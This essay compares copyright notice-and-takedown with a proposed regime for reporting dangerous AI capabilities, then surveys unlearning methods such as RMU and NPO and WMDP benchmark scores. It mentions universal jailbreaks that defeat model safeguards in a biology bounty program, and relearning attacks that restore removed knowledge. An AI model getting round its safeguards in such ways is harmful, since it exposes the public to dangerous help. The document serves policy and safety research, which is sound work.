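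Senders of bad notices rarely face consequences. In September 2023, a public access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, complained to YouTube about fifteen videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who had used short excerpts from the station's recordings of city meetings. YouTube removed the videos and disabled the group's account days before a local election. Channel 781 sued the station for misrepresentation. A federal court ruled in 2026 that a sender needs only a subjective belief that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. Gedlu writes in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the journalists, will appeal.

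A video site loses almost nothing when it deletes one lawful clip, but an AI developer that makes its model worse at chemistry may lose paying customers. The developer would therefore have a reason to resist sweeping complaints, which hosts mostly don't have, and its rivals would have a reason to send them. Urban and Quilter found that businesses targeting apparent competitors sent 57 percent of the early notices asking Google to remove links. A company could likewise report a competitor's model in the hope of making it less useful, and the developer would have to choose between damaging its model and losing its legal protection.

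### Why large hosts turned to automatic matching

Urban and colleagues interviewed online services and grouped them by how they handled takedown notices. Most were what they called "DMCA Classic", after the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. These services received few notices and had people read them. "DMCA Auto" services received huge numbers and processed them with software. "DMCA Plus" services did more than the law requires, such as letting trusted senders remove material directly or scanning uploads for known works. Services that automated their processing tended to adopt these extra measures gradually, because waiting for complaints and handling them one by one had become unmanageable.

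YouTube's Content ID is the best-known example. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a film or song, and the system computes a digital fingerprint, a compact description of how it looks or sounds. The system compares every upload with these fingerprints. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and collect the advertising revenue, or track its viewing figures. The owner does not have to find and report each copy, so the system works as a voluntary form of stay-down.

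YouTube's Content ID handles far more copyright claims than notices could. It generated 2.5 billion claims in 2025, more than 99 percent of all copyright actions on the site, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Owners chose to earn money from the video in over 90 percent of cases, so a system that began as a defense against piracy has become a way of licensing it. They had received more than $12 billion by the end of 2024.

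Only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID in 2025, compared with nearly 300,000 who used the public complaint form. YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once submitted public domain footage of a NASA Mars rover, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA. YouTube judged more than 6 percent of requests made through the public form in late 2023 to be deliberate abuse, over ten times the rate for its restricted tools.

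Uploaders disputed only 0.51 percent of Content ID claims in 2025, but they won 67 percent of those disputes, more than eight million in all. An uploader wins when the claimant withdraws the claim or fails to respond within 30 days, without a ruling from a neutral judge, so some claims may have failed only because the claimant did not respond. The undisputed claims are also hard to interpret, because many people will accept a wrong claim to avoid a conflict with a record company.

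In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. It flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone, mainly because "copyright trolls" had claimed works they did not own, and missed 45 percent of those it should have caught. These rates come from a test set, not ordinary uploads, so they do not mean that nearly half of the 2.5 billion claims are wrong. They do suggest that a low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers blamed YouTube's rules on access more than the matching technology, which they considered advanced, and found that major record labels got better protection than independent ones.

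Pirates also still get past Content ID. A 2025 report by the research firm Adalytics identified unauthorized films and shows on YouTube with more than 250 million views. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* there, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. YouTube responded that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the previous year.

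Most small hosts did not adopt automated filtering. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, which few other companies could afford, and a site that gets a dozen notices a month doesn't need such a system. Some smaller services with a serious piracy problem instead gave copyright owners direct access to their systems, because they lacked the bargaining power to refuse. The small services interviewed worried that courts or copyright owners would come to treat filtering as the standard. Karaganis and Urban thought the cost of filtering systems gave a competitive advantage to the large companies that already had them.

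AI developers could not copy this solution directly, because it depends on reference files and nobody can supply one for the ability to plan an attack on a water plant.

### Search engines and pages that stay online

Delisting a page from search results leaves it online, but copyright owners often settle for this because they cannot get the page removed from the pirate's server. They complained to Urban and colleagues about foreign sites that ignore notices and are beyond the reach of American courts. The three most frequently reported web domains in 2025 all belonged to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books and papers, and had hundreds of millions of links in total.

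Google removed 54 percent of the links reported in 2025, took no action on 3 percent, and had already received complaints about another 8 percent. About 35 percent were not in its search index. Google blacklists these addresses so that they will not appear later, a kind of stay-down that section 512 does not require. Pirate sites respond by moving to new addresses, which the notice senders' programs then try to predict.

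European privacy law produced a different kind of delisting. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a forced property sale to recover Mario Costeja González's debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their own names if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even if the original page is lawful. This became known as the "right to be forgotten". The newspaper kept its page, and other searches could still lead to it.

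The court limited the geographical reach of the right in 2019, after the French privacy regulator ordered Google to delist links worldwide. EU law requires a search engine to remove the links from its versions for all member states, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. It neither requires worldwide removal nor forbids a national authority from ordering it. Someone searching from New York can therefore usually still find the links.

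Search engines also have to avoid drawing attention to what they hide. When Bing removes a link for copyright reasons, it puts a notice at the bottom of the affected results page. For removals under the right to be forgotten, it instead links to a notice on every results page in the countries concerned, presumably because a notice that appeared only for certain names would reveal who had requested removals.

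Google refuses these privacy requests far more often than copyright requests. *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten* (Theo Bertram, Elie Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.2 million links submitted to Google for delisting since the 2014 ruling. Google had refused somewhat more than half. Those five years of requests amounted to less than six hours of copyright requests at the 2025 rate, few enough for people to consider each one. The legal test also requires the search engine to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. And a wrong refusal normally leads to a complaint to a regulator rather than automatic damages.

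A notice about a dangerous capability would resemble a privacy request more than a copyright claim. Somebody would have to weigh the danger against legitimate uses, and there might be few enough notices for people to read them. The record on privacy requests suggests that a recipient can refuse a large share of complaints under those conditions. But if missing one valid notice exposed the developer to ruinous damages, the developer would have much the same reason to give in as a host facing copyright claims.

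### Two readings of the record

Internet companies regard the safe harbor as one of the main reasons their industry exists. An entrepreneur told Karaganis and Urban that notice and takedown was "written into the DNA" of the sector. Others said that without the safe harbor, copyright damages could easily have put them out of business. Copyright owners also relied on notice and takedown because a notice costs much less than a lawsuit, but they thought the procedure inadequate against large-scale piracy.

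These are the opinions of people who benefited, and the sector might have grown anyway. A better test would compare similar companies with and without legal protection. The Harvard economist Josh Lerner came close in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011). A US appeals court had ruled in 2008 that a cable company did not itself infringe copyright by letting customers record programs on its servers. Lerner found that venture capital investment in American cloud computing companies then rose relative to that in Europe. His study supports the general claim that investors care about copyright liability, but the ruling concerned direct infringement, not section 512.

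The safe harbor was also less useful to small companies than its wording suggests. Universal Music sued the video site Veoh in 2007. Veoh won under section 512, but the litigation was expensive, and the company went bankrupt in 2010, before the appeal was decided. YouTube, which Google had bought in 2006, could afford to defend itself against Viacom for seven years.

Critics see neglect in the same history. In the European debate, copyright owners complained of a "value gap", arguing that the law let platforms profit from unlicensed material without paying royalties (Husovec 2018, *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement*). Dominic Young, a publishing technology executive whom Waugh interviewed, argued that because nobody is liable until the owner complains, the owner has to police the whole internet and can usually get no more than removal. The platform and the uploader, he said,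 keep what they earned before then.

The history of Content ID gives this argument some support. YouTube announced the matching system in October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued. The system could catch many repeat uploads without waiting for a notice each time, and section 512 had not made YouTube introduce it. The lawsuit and the prospect of licensing deals with film and music companies are more plausible reasons why it did. But the matching technology was new, so it is hard to say how much earlier YouTube could reasonably have introduced it.

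Better evidence comes from outside copyright. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts. They generally had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours. Before the law, they had risked only losing their exemption from liability. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2022) found that posts became less hateful after the law, and that hate crimes against refugees fell more in places where more people used far-right social media. Evidently the networks could have done more to moderate posts before the law. The study did not measure how many lawful posts they also removed.

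The European Union partly accepted the critics' view in its 2019 copyright directive. Large services for sharing users' uploads must now try to obtain licenses and make their best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified in advance and to keep removed works from returning. Services under three years old with annual turnover below €10 million have lighter duties, because the cost of filtering could keep new companies out of the market.

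## What a notice about a dangerous capability would have to contain

A host that receives a copyright notice compares the material with the copyrighted work to check the complaint, and uses the address in the notice to find what it must delete. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) points out that copyright owners have no address to give for data inside an AI model. The post reports finding no major AI lawsuit that relied on the section 512 procedure.

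Someone who reports a dangerous capability has to describe what the model can do and then prove it. This is harder than reporting copyright infringement because there is no original to compare with the model's output, as there is when a novelist reports that a model has copied her book.

### Replacing the work and the address

A notice would have to identify the exact model and how the sender accessed it, which together are the nearest thing to an address. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, which affects the applicable law. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.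 Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. For an open-weight model, the sender should also identify the file and any changes to it, because whoever retrained the model may have added the dangerous ability.

The notice should describe a task, in place of the copyrighted work that a copyright notice identifies. The description should cover what the user knows at the start, what the user can achieve with the model's help, and how to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The notice also needs a demonstration that the developer can repeat, with the prompts, the settings and the results of every attempt. Finally, it needs evidence that the model helps more than a search engine or a textbook does. Without that evidence, people could send notices about any model that can provide the information in a university library.

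Asking for all this helps the recipient act quickly, but long forms put senders off. Longpre and colleagues found that one OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Their own system, FLARE-AI, requires six and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant. Recipients also want to know whether the sender has published the flaw or is about to, since that determines how urgent it is, but only two of the organizations surveyed ask.

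### A sample notice

The notice below is invented, and its task is repairing a clock, so all of it can safely appear in print.

Suppose the Horology Laboratory at Northtown University sends a notice to Example AI's safety reports office. The notice names a contact at the laboratory and identifies the model as the May 4, 2026 version of Example-3, tested from Canada between June 1 and 12 in the public app with web search off. It reports that an adult who has never repaired a clock can use the model to get a stopped mantel clock running within three hours, and that the clock then keeps time to within two minutes over a day. An attachment contains the opening prompt and all 50 answers to it, each from a new chat. A clockmaker judged 41 of them correct and complete. For comparison, the laboratory gave 40 beginners identical clocks and divided them at random. With the model, 14 of 20 succeeded,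 while 5 of 20 did with a search engine and a repair manual. The laboratory reports no known harm. It discloses that the prompt also worked on one other company's model and that the company has received a separate notice. The laboratory has told nobody else and will not publish before September 1. It declares that it has checked these statements with reasonable care and has no financial interest in a competing model.

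Item 6 is the most important. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in about 1 in 100 such trials. The 41 good answers in item 5 would not have been enough, because the repair manual presumably contains good instructions too. The sender deliberately doesn't tell the company how to fix the model, because the developer is better placed to choose the fix.

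A real notice would be harder to write, because researchers can't let 20 amateurs try to make a nerve agent and count the successes. They would have to use substitutes, such as asking experts to grade written plans or giving beginners harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, and a developer could dispute whether success at the substitute predicts success at the real thing. Trials with human participants are also expensive, so if every sender had to run one, few people outside governments and large companies could send a notice. It would probably be better to require only the demonstration from the sender and have a testing body make the comparison.

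### Why one bad answer proves little

The sender of a notice should report every attempt, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and nonsense the next time. If a model answers a hard question correctly in 1 of 100 attempts on average, someone who asks 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer, and could attach only that one to the notice.

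A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous, however, if its user can check the results. A hacker can run each piece of attack code to see whether it works, so one success in 100 may be enough, but someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell the one good recipe from the 99 bad ones.

OpenAI sets the test for its biology reward program in advance, which avoids arguments about proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The prompt had to make the model answer five preset safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program ongoing.

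It is easy to check whether somebody has met OpenAI's test, a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer its five questions. But a jailbreak shows only that the safeguards failed, not that the answers would help an amateur. OpenAI also chose the questions in advance, so an outsider who discovered a danger they didn't cover couldn't claim the prize. A notice law could likewise use an official list of dangerous tasks, but it would need a separate way to report dangers not on the list, perhaps with a heavier burden of proof.

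### Keeping the evidence secret

Urban and colleagues could measure how many copyright notices were questionable because the notices were in public archives. A convincing demonstration that a model can help make a nerve agent cannot go into such an archive, because anyone who read it would get the same help. The notice could instead be split in two. The public part would name the model and state the broad type of danger, the date and the outcome, while the developer and a testing body would keep the demonstration confidential.

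Collecting the confidential parts in one place creates a target for thieves, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. The person reporting can download the report and choose who receives it. This is safer, but nobody has a complete record that would show whether senders and developers are behaving well.

Some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. Their own system checks for such material at the first step and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. A law on capability notices would need a similar route for any demonstration that the sender could not lawfully keep or transmit.

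Secrecy also makes it harder to warn other developers. Different models often share a flaw, yet the FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that route each report by its tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cybersecurity.

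The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. OpenAI's biology program removes that pressure, because a nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A legal deadline could replace the pressure, but only if someone besides the developer knows the date.

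Cryptography provides a recent example of disclosure to a government. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but they told the public that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

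In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described AI-discovered attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use. Deciding case by case how much to publish seems sensible, and a notice regime could do the same. But the December case is an imperfect model for such a regime. The companies made the discoveries themselves, so no outsider had to persuade them, and the main remedy is for everyone to replace the vulnerable cryptography. The closest thing to a capability fix is the companies' promise to strengthen safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks, and the public cannot check how well those safeguards work.

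### Who may send a notice

The argument for letting anyone send a notice is that more people would find more problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside testing offers scale, diversity and independence, since thousands of people are willing to do it and most have no commercial ties to the developer. But a regime open to everyone would also attract automated junk notices like those Automattic receives, and reading a bad notice about biology takes much longer than checking a link.

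Accrediting testers would reduce the volume of notices, provided that the developer does not choose them. OpenAI invites a vetted list of biology specialists to its bounty program and reviews applications from others. Klyman and colleagues warn that companies that select their own researchers are likely to play favorites. It would be better for an independent body to accredit testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), for example, suggests that Britain's national accreditation service could certify firms that test AI.

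Governments already have institutes that test models, but in late 2026 these institutes are poorly placed to run a notice regime. Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access. In September, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

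The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is weaker. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration completed a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

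A separate executive order from June created classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. The same objection would apply to an agency that wrote the rules for capability notices, sent the notices and judged the repairs.

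Most of these arrangements concern models before release. Investigating a released model is easier because an institute can open an account like anyone else, though it may still need the developer's help to test the model without filters.

A reasonable compromise would let anyone file a report but start the legal deadline only once an accredited tester or public institute had confirmed it. The law would also need a rule for reports awaiting confirmation. If they had no legal effect, a developer could ignore a student's convincing evidence for months, but accreditation would achieve little if every report counted as knowledge of the capability. One option is to require the developer to forward any credible report for confirmation within a few days.

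### Notices against legitimate science

Campaigners, as well as rivals, might use notices to make a model worse, and they could do it for sincere reasons. A group opposed to genetic engineering could describe a model's ability to edit plant genes as a weapons risk. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgments on which people may disagree.

The comparison with a textbook would stop many of these notices, since a model that only explains standard virology adds little to what a library offers. Penalties could deter others, and a capability law could go further than section 512 by punishing reckless senders as well as dishonest ones. The law should probably limit these penalties to formal notices, so that students who make honest mistakes in ordinary reports need not fear a lawsuit.

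An accurate notice can cause more trouble than a false one, because the capability it describes may also have good uses. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic can help chemists make safer drugs and help a criminal choose a poison, and a careful test could confirm both uses. If the notice is confidential, the chemists who would lose access to the capability may never hear of it. A testing body could consult scientists with security clearance before it confirms a notice, so that at least someone has a chance to object.

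### Protecting the people who look for problems

Collecting evidence for a notice can look exactly like misuse, because the sender has to ask repeatedly for dangerous help. Developers' terms of service generally forbid such requests, and their monitoring systems try to detect them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It also describes researchers who chose less sensitive topics to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

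Their remedy, the safe harbor for outside researchers, has a legal and a technical part. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure. Their shorter account, also titled *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, says that US researchers worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law on hacking, and a copyright provision against breaking digital locks. OpenAI gave researchers some reason to worry when it alleged in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times* that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The technical part is a promise not to suspend or slow down a tester's account.

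The group examined seven leading developers and found that none offered complete protection. Most protected only traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and not research on questions like whether a model could help develop cyberweapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere went somewhat further. That review is more than two years old, and companies have since expanded their rewards for outside testers.

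Security flaws still get better treatment than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's security program paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its top reward is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the top prize for a universal biology jailbreak. A public program that OpenAI launched in March 2026 covers abuse and safety risks but excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to occasional private campaigns.

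A notice regime would give developers a new reason to discourage testing. If the law, like section 512, also protected a developer that had received no notice and knew of no specific problem, the developer could keep its protection by making problems hard to find. For example, it might suspend the accounts of researchers who could otherwise find problems and send notices. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to protect researchers as a condition of the safe harbor.

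The main difficulty is that criminals can claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, and suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for testers in advance. Advance approval makes most sense for the most dangerous subjects, where even an honest tester produces material that others could misuse. Approval matters less for open-weight models, because researchers can test them on their own computers without an account that could be suspended.

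## How a capability is removed from trained weights

A developer that receives a confirmed notice can train a new model without the offending data or alter the existing model's weights. Training a new model gives the firmest assurance that the data no longer influences the model, but it costs far more. Altering the weights tends to destroy useful knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge. Some researchers hope to limit that damage by first finding the weights responsible for the dangerous capability.

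### Retraining without the data

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, as Bogen and colleagues note. The developer deletes the unwanted examples from its training data and trains a new model on the rest, so the deleted examples cannot influence the new model's weights.

Retraining is a poor answer to a single notice. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months, so a thirty-day deadline could pass before the run finished, and the developer would lose what it had spent training the old model. It could address several notices in one run, but people would keep using the faulty model in the meantime. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data can behave differently. The developer would therefore have to test the replacement from scratch, and might find a new dangerous capability in it.

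Some methods redo only part of the training and still guarantee that the chosen examples have no influence. They work only if the developer trained the original model in a special way, so nobody can apply them afterwards to a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B. They also still take a great deal of compute for models of that size.

Even a developer with unlimited time and money would have to decide what to delete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because the data included personal photographs in which he appears. A model trained without any papers on nerve agents might likewise infer a good deal about them from ordinary chemistry. The developer would have to guess how much chemistry to leave out, and would learn whether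 the guess was correct only after paying for the whole training run.

### Scrambling the model's internal activations

Most researchers therefore start from the finished model and train it a little more to make it worse at one thing. They need a "forget set" of texts about the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of texts the model should still handle normally. A notice describes a task and includes some prompts and answers, but it doesn't include either set, so the developer must work out from the notice what belongs in each.

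*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a test of dangerous knowledge. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. RMU corrupts the activations for dangerous text and is designed to leave those for other text unchanged.

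Training always consists of adjusting the weights to make some number, called the loss, as small as possible. RMU's loss has two terms. The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations that the model being trained produces for that token at one chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to have length 1 and fixed throughout training. It gives a random direction, and the number $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it. The double bars with the small 2s stand for squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for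 the average over texts. The loss falls as the activations for dangerous text approach $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a large vector unrelated to the text.

The retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $x_r$ is a text of $L_r$ tokens from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the list of activations that an untouched copy of the original model produces for the same token. This term grows whenever the repair changes how the model processes harmless text. The full loss is

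$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

and the number $\alpha$ sets how much the developer cares about avoiding side effects.

Suppose each token had only two activations. If a dangerous token has activations (2, 1), $\mathbf{u}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, then the target is (6, 8) and the squared distance to it is 4² + 7² = 65. The forget term can therefore fall by at most 65. If an adjustment to the weights achieved this but also moved a harmless token from (3, 1) to (4, 1), the retain term would rise by 1. With $\alpha$ at 100, that would add 100 to the total, more than the forget term could take off, so training would favor a different adjustment.

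Li and colleagues found that large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text. They had to update only three layers, which saves memory. For biology, their forget set was the research papers behind their test questions, and their retain set was general Wikipedia articles. They also assembled harmless texts about biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them because training on such similar text tended to bring the unwanted knowledge back. As a result, the retain set did not specify which parts of biology the model should keep.

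### Training in reverse

A more obvious method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the text in the forget set less probable instead of more probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that because the loss has no lower limit, the method keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. The model quickly loses its general abilities and begins to write gibberish.

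Their replacement, also called NPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the unwanted answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under repair gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives it, and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen in advance. The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1 and shrinks. As it approaches zero, so does the loss, and the pressure on the weights fades. With $\beta$ at 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely than before exerts about 2 percent of the push it would under gradient ascent.

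Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10 percent of the set, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results for 50 percent or more. But an invented author is an easy target because no other knowledge depends on her. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard methods work when the target is isolated in this way, but they damage the model's expertise in neighboring areas when the subject has both good and bad uses.

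### The WMDP test and the scores since 2024

Li and colleagues released RMU with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Publishing questions about real weapons recipes would have been dangerous, so academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to such a recipe, resembles it or forms part of it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

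A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Li and colleagues had some evidence that their public questions were a fair substitute for more sensitive ones. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the method.

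Researchers usually report a WMDP score together with one on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to show what the model has lost. RMU was the first method to greatly lower the WMDP score while only slightly lowering the MMLU score. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on the model Zephyr-7B. None got the WMDP biology score below 43 percent, and each lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points.

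| Source and method | Model | WMDP subject | WMDP, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RMU | Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Li and colleagues, RMU | Yi-34B | Biology | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, RMU for comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Computer security | 57.6 → 28.7 | 65.1 → 52.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, best combination | Llama-3.1-8B | Computer security | 57.6 → 25.9 | 65.1 → 64.7 |

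The last row, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is among the strongest results so far. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many kinds of text share, and that ordinary unlearning mainly changes those directions and so affects everything else that uses them. Removing the shared directions from each adjustment, a technique other researchers had devised, raised RMU's MMLU score from 52.8 to 64.1 and barely changed its WMDP score. Xiao and colleagues added a second, similar correction, mainly to make the knowledge harder to restore by further training.

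The third row shows why a single published figure deserves little weight. RMU lowered the MMLU score by one point when its inventors ran it and by twelve when Xiao and colleagues ran it on another model with other data and settings. Researchers have an obvious reason to tune their own method more carefully than a competing one, but the choice of model may also explain much of the gap.

Other recent results are less impressive. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned to score close to 25 percent on WMDP. Their MMLU scores ranged from 41.4 to 54.2 percent, and a method built to resist relearning scored lowest. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported a method that beats RMU on both tests but still lowers the model's MMLU score.

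The methods have improved a good deal on this benchmark since 2024. But the models in these experiments are small, with at most 34 billion weights in the table above. A model that can't pick the right option scores 25 percent by guessing, but it might still help somebody who asked in a different way.

### Damage to neighboring knowledge

An average over many subjects hides damage to one of them. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science were largely intact, but its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, fell sharply. Li and colleagues concluded that their method had removed introductory knowledge it should have kept. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, which a notice about nerve agents would call for, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

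*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how removing a capability damages related harmless knowledge. It tests twelve methods on four models, with separate results for the target material, harmless text from the same field, and general text. One measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After RMU, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose about 10,000-fold on the dangerous material and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, which the model was supposed to keep. It did not rise on general text, so a tester who looked only there would report no side effects and miss damage that a virologist would notice.

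Three of the twelve methods left Llama-3.1-8B practically unchanged on Ataee and Triantafillou's main measure, which tracks how sensitive the weights are to a given subject. Others disturbed the neighboring subject as much as the target. The pattern also varied between models, so a developer can't rely on a method's record with somebody else's model.

Removing a capability can also damage the model's knowledge of distant subjects. *RippleBench* (2025) starts from 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions and adds about 353,000 questions on subjects at increasing distances from them. With the removal method ELM, the model's accuracy recovered smoothly as the questions got farther from the target, but with TAR and GradDiff it dropped steeply at every distance.

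*PreUnlearn* (2026) studies how to predict which other knowledge will be damaged when a developer makes a model forget something. A testing body could use a reliable forecast when deciding whether to confirm a notice, and could show it to the scientists who would be affected. Without one, the developer has to make the change and then test for damage.

### A programming language as a stand-in

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a takedown. The two researchers, at the AI company Reflection, looked for a repair that a developer could apply after a test revealed a dangerous capability. The repair had to remove the capability, leave related skills intact and withstand attempts to undo it. They used harmless skills as substitutes for dangerous ones, mainly the ability to write Perl programs, and counted a program as correct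 only if it ran and passed its tests. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

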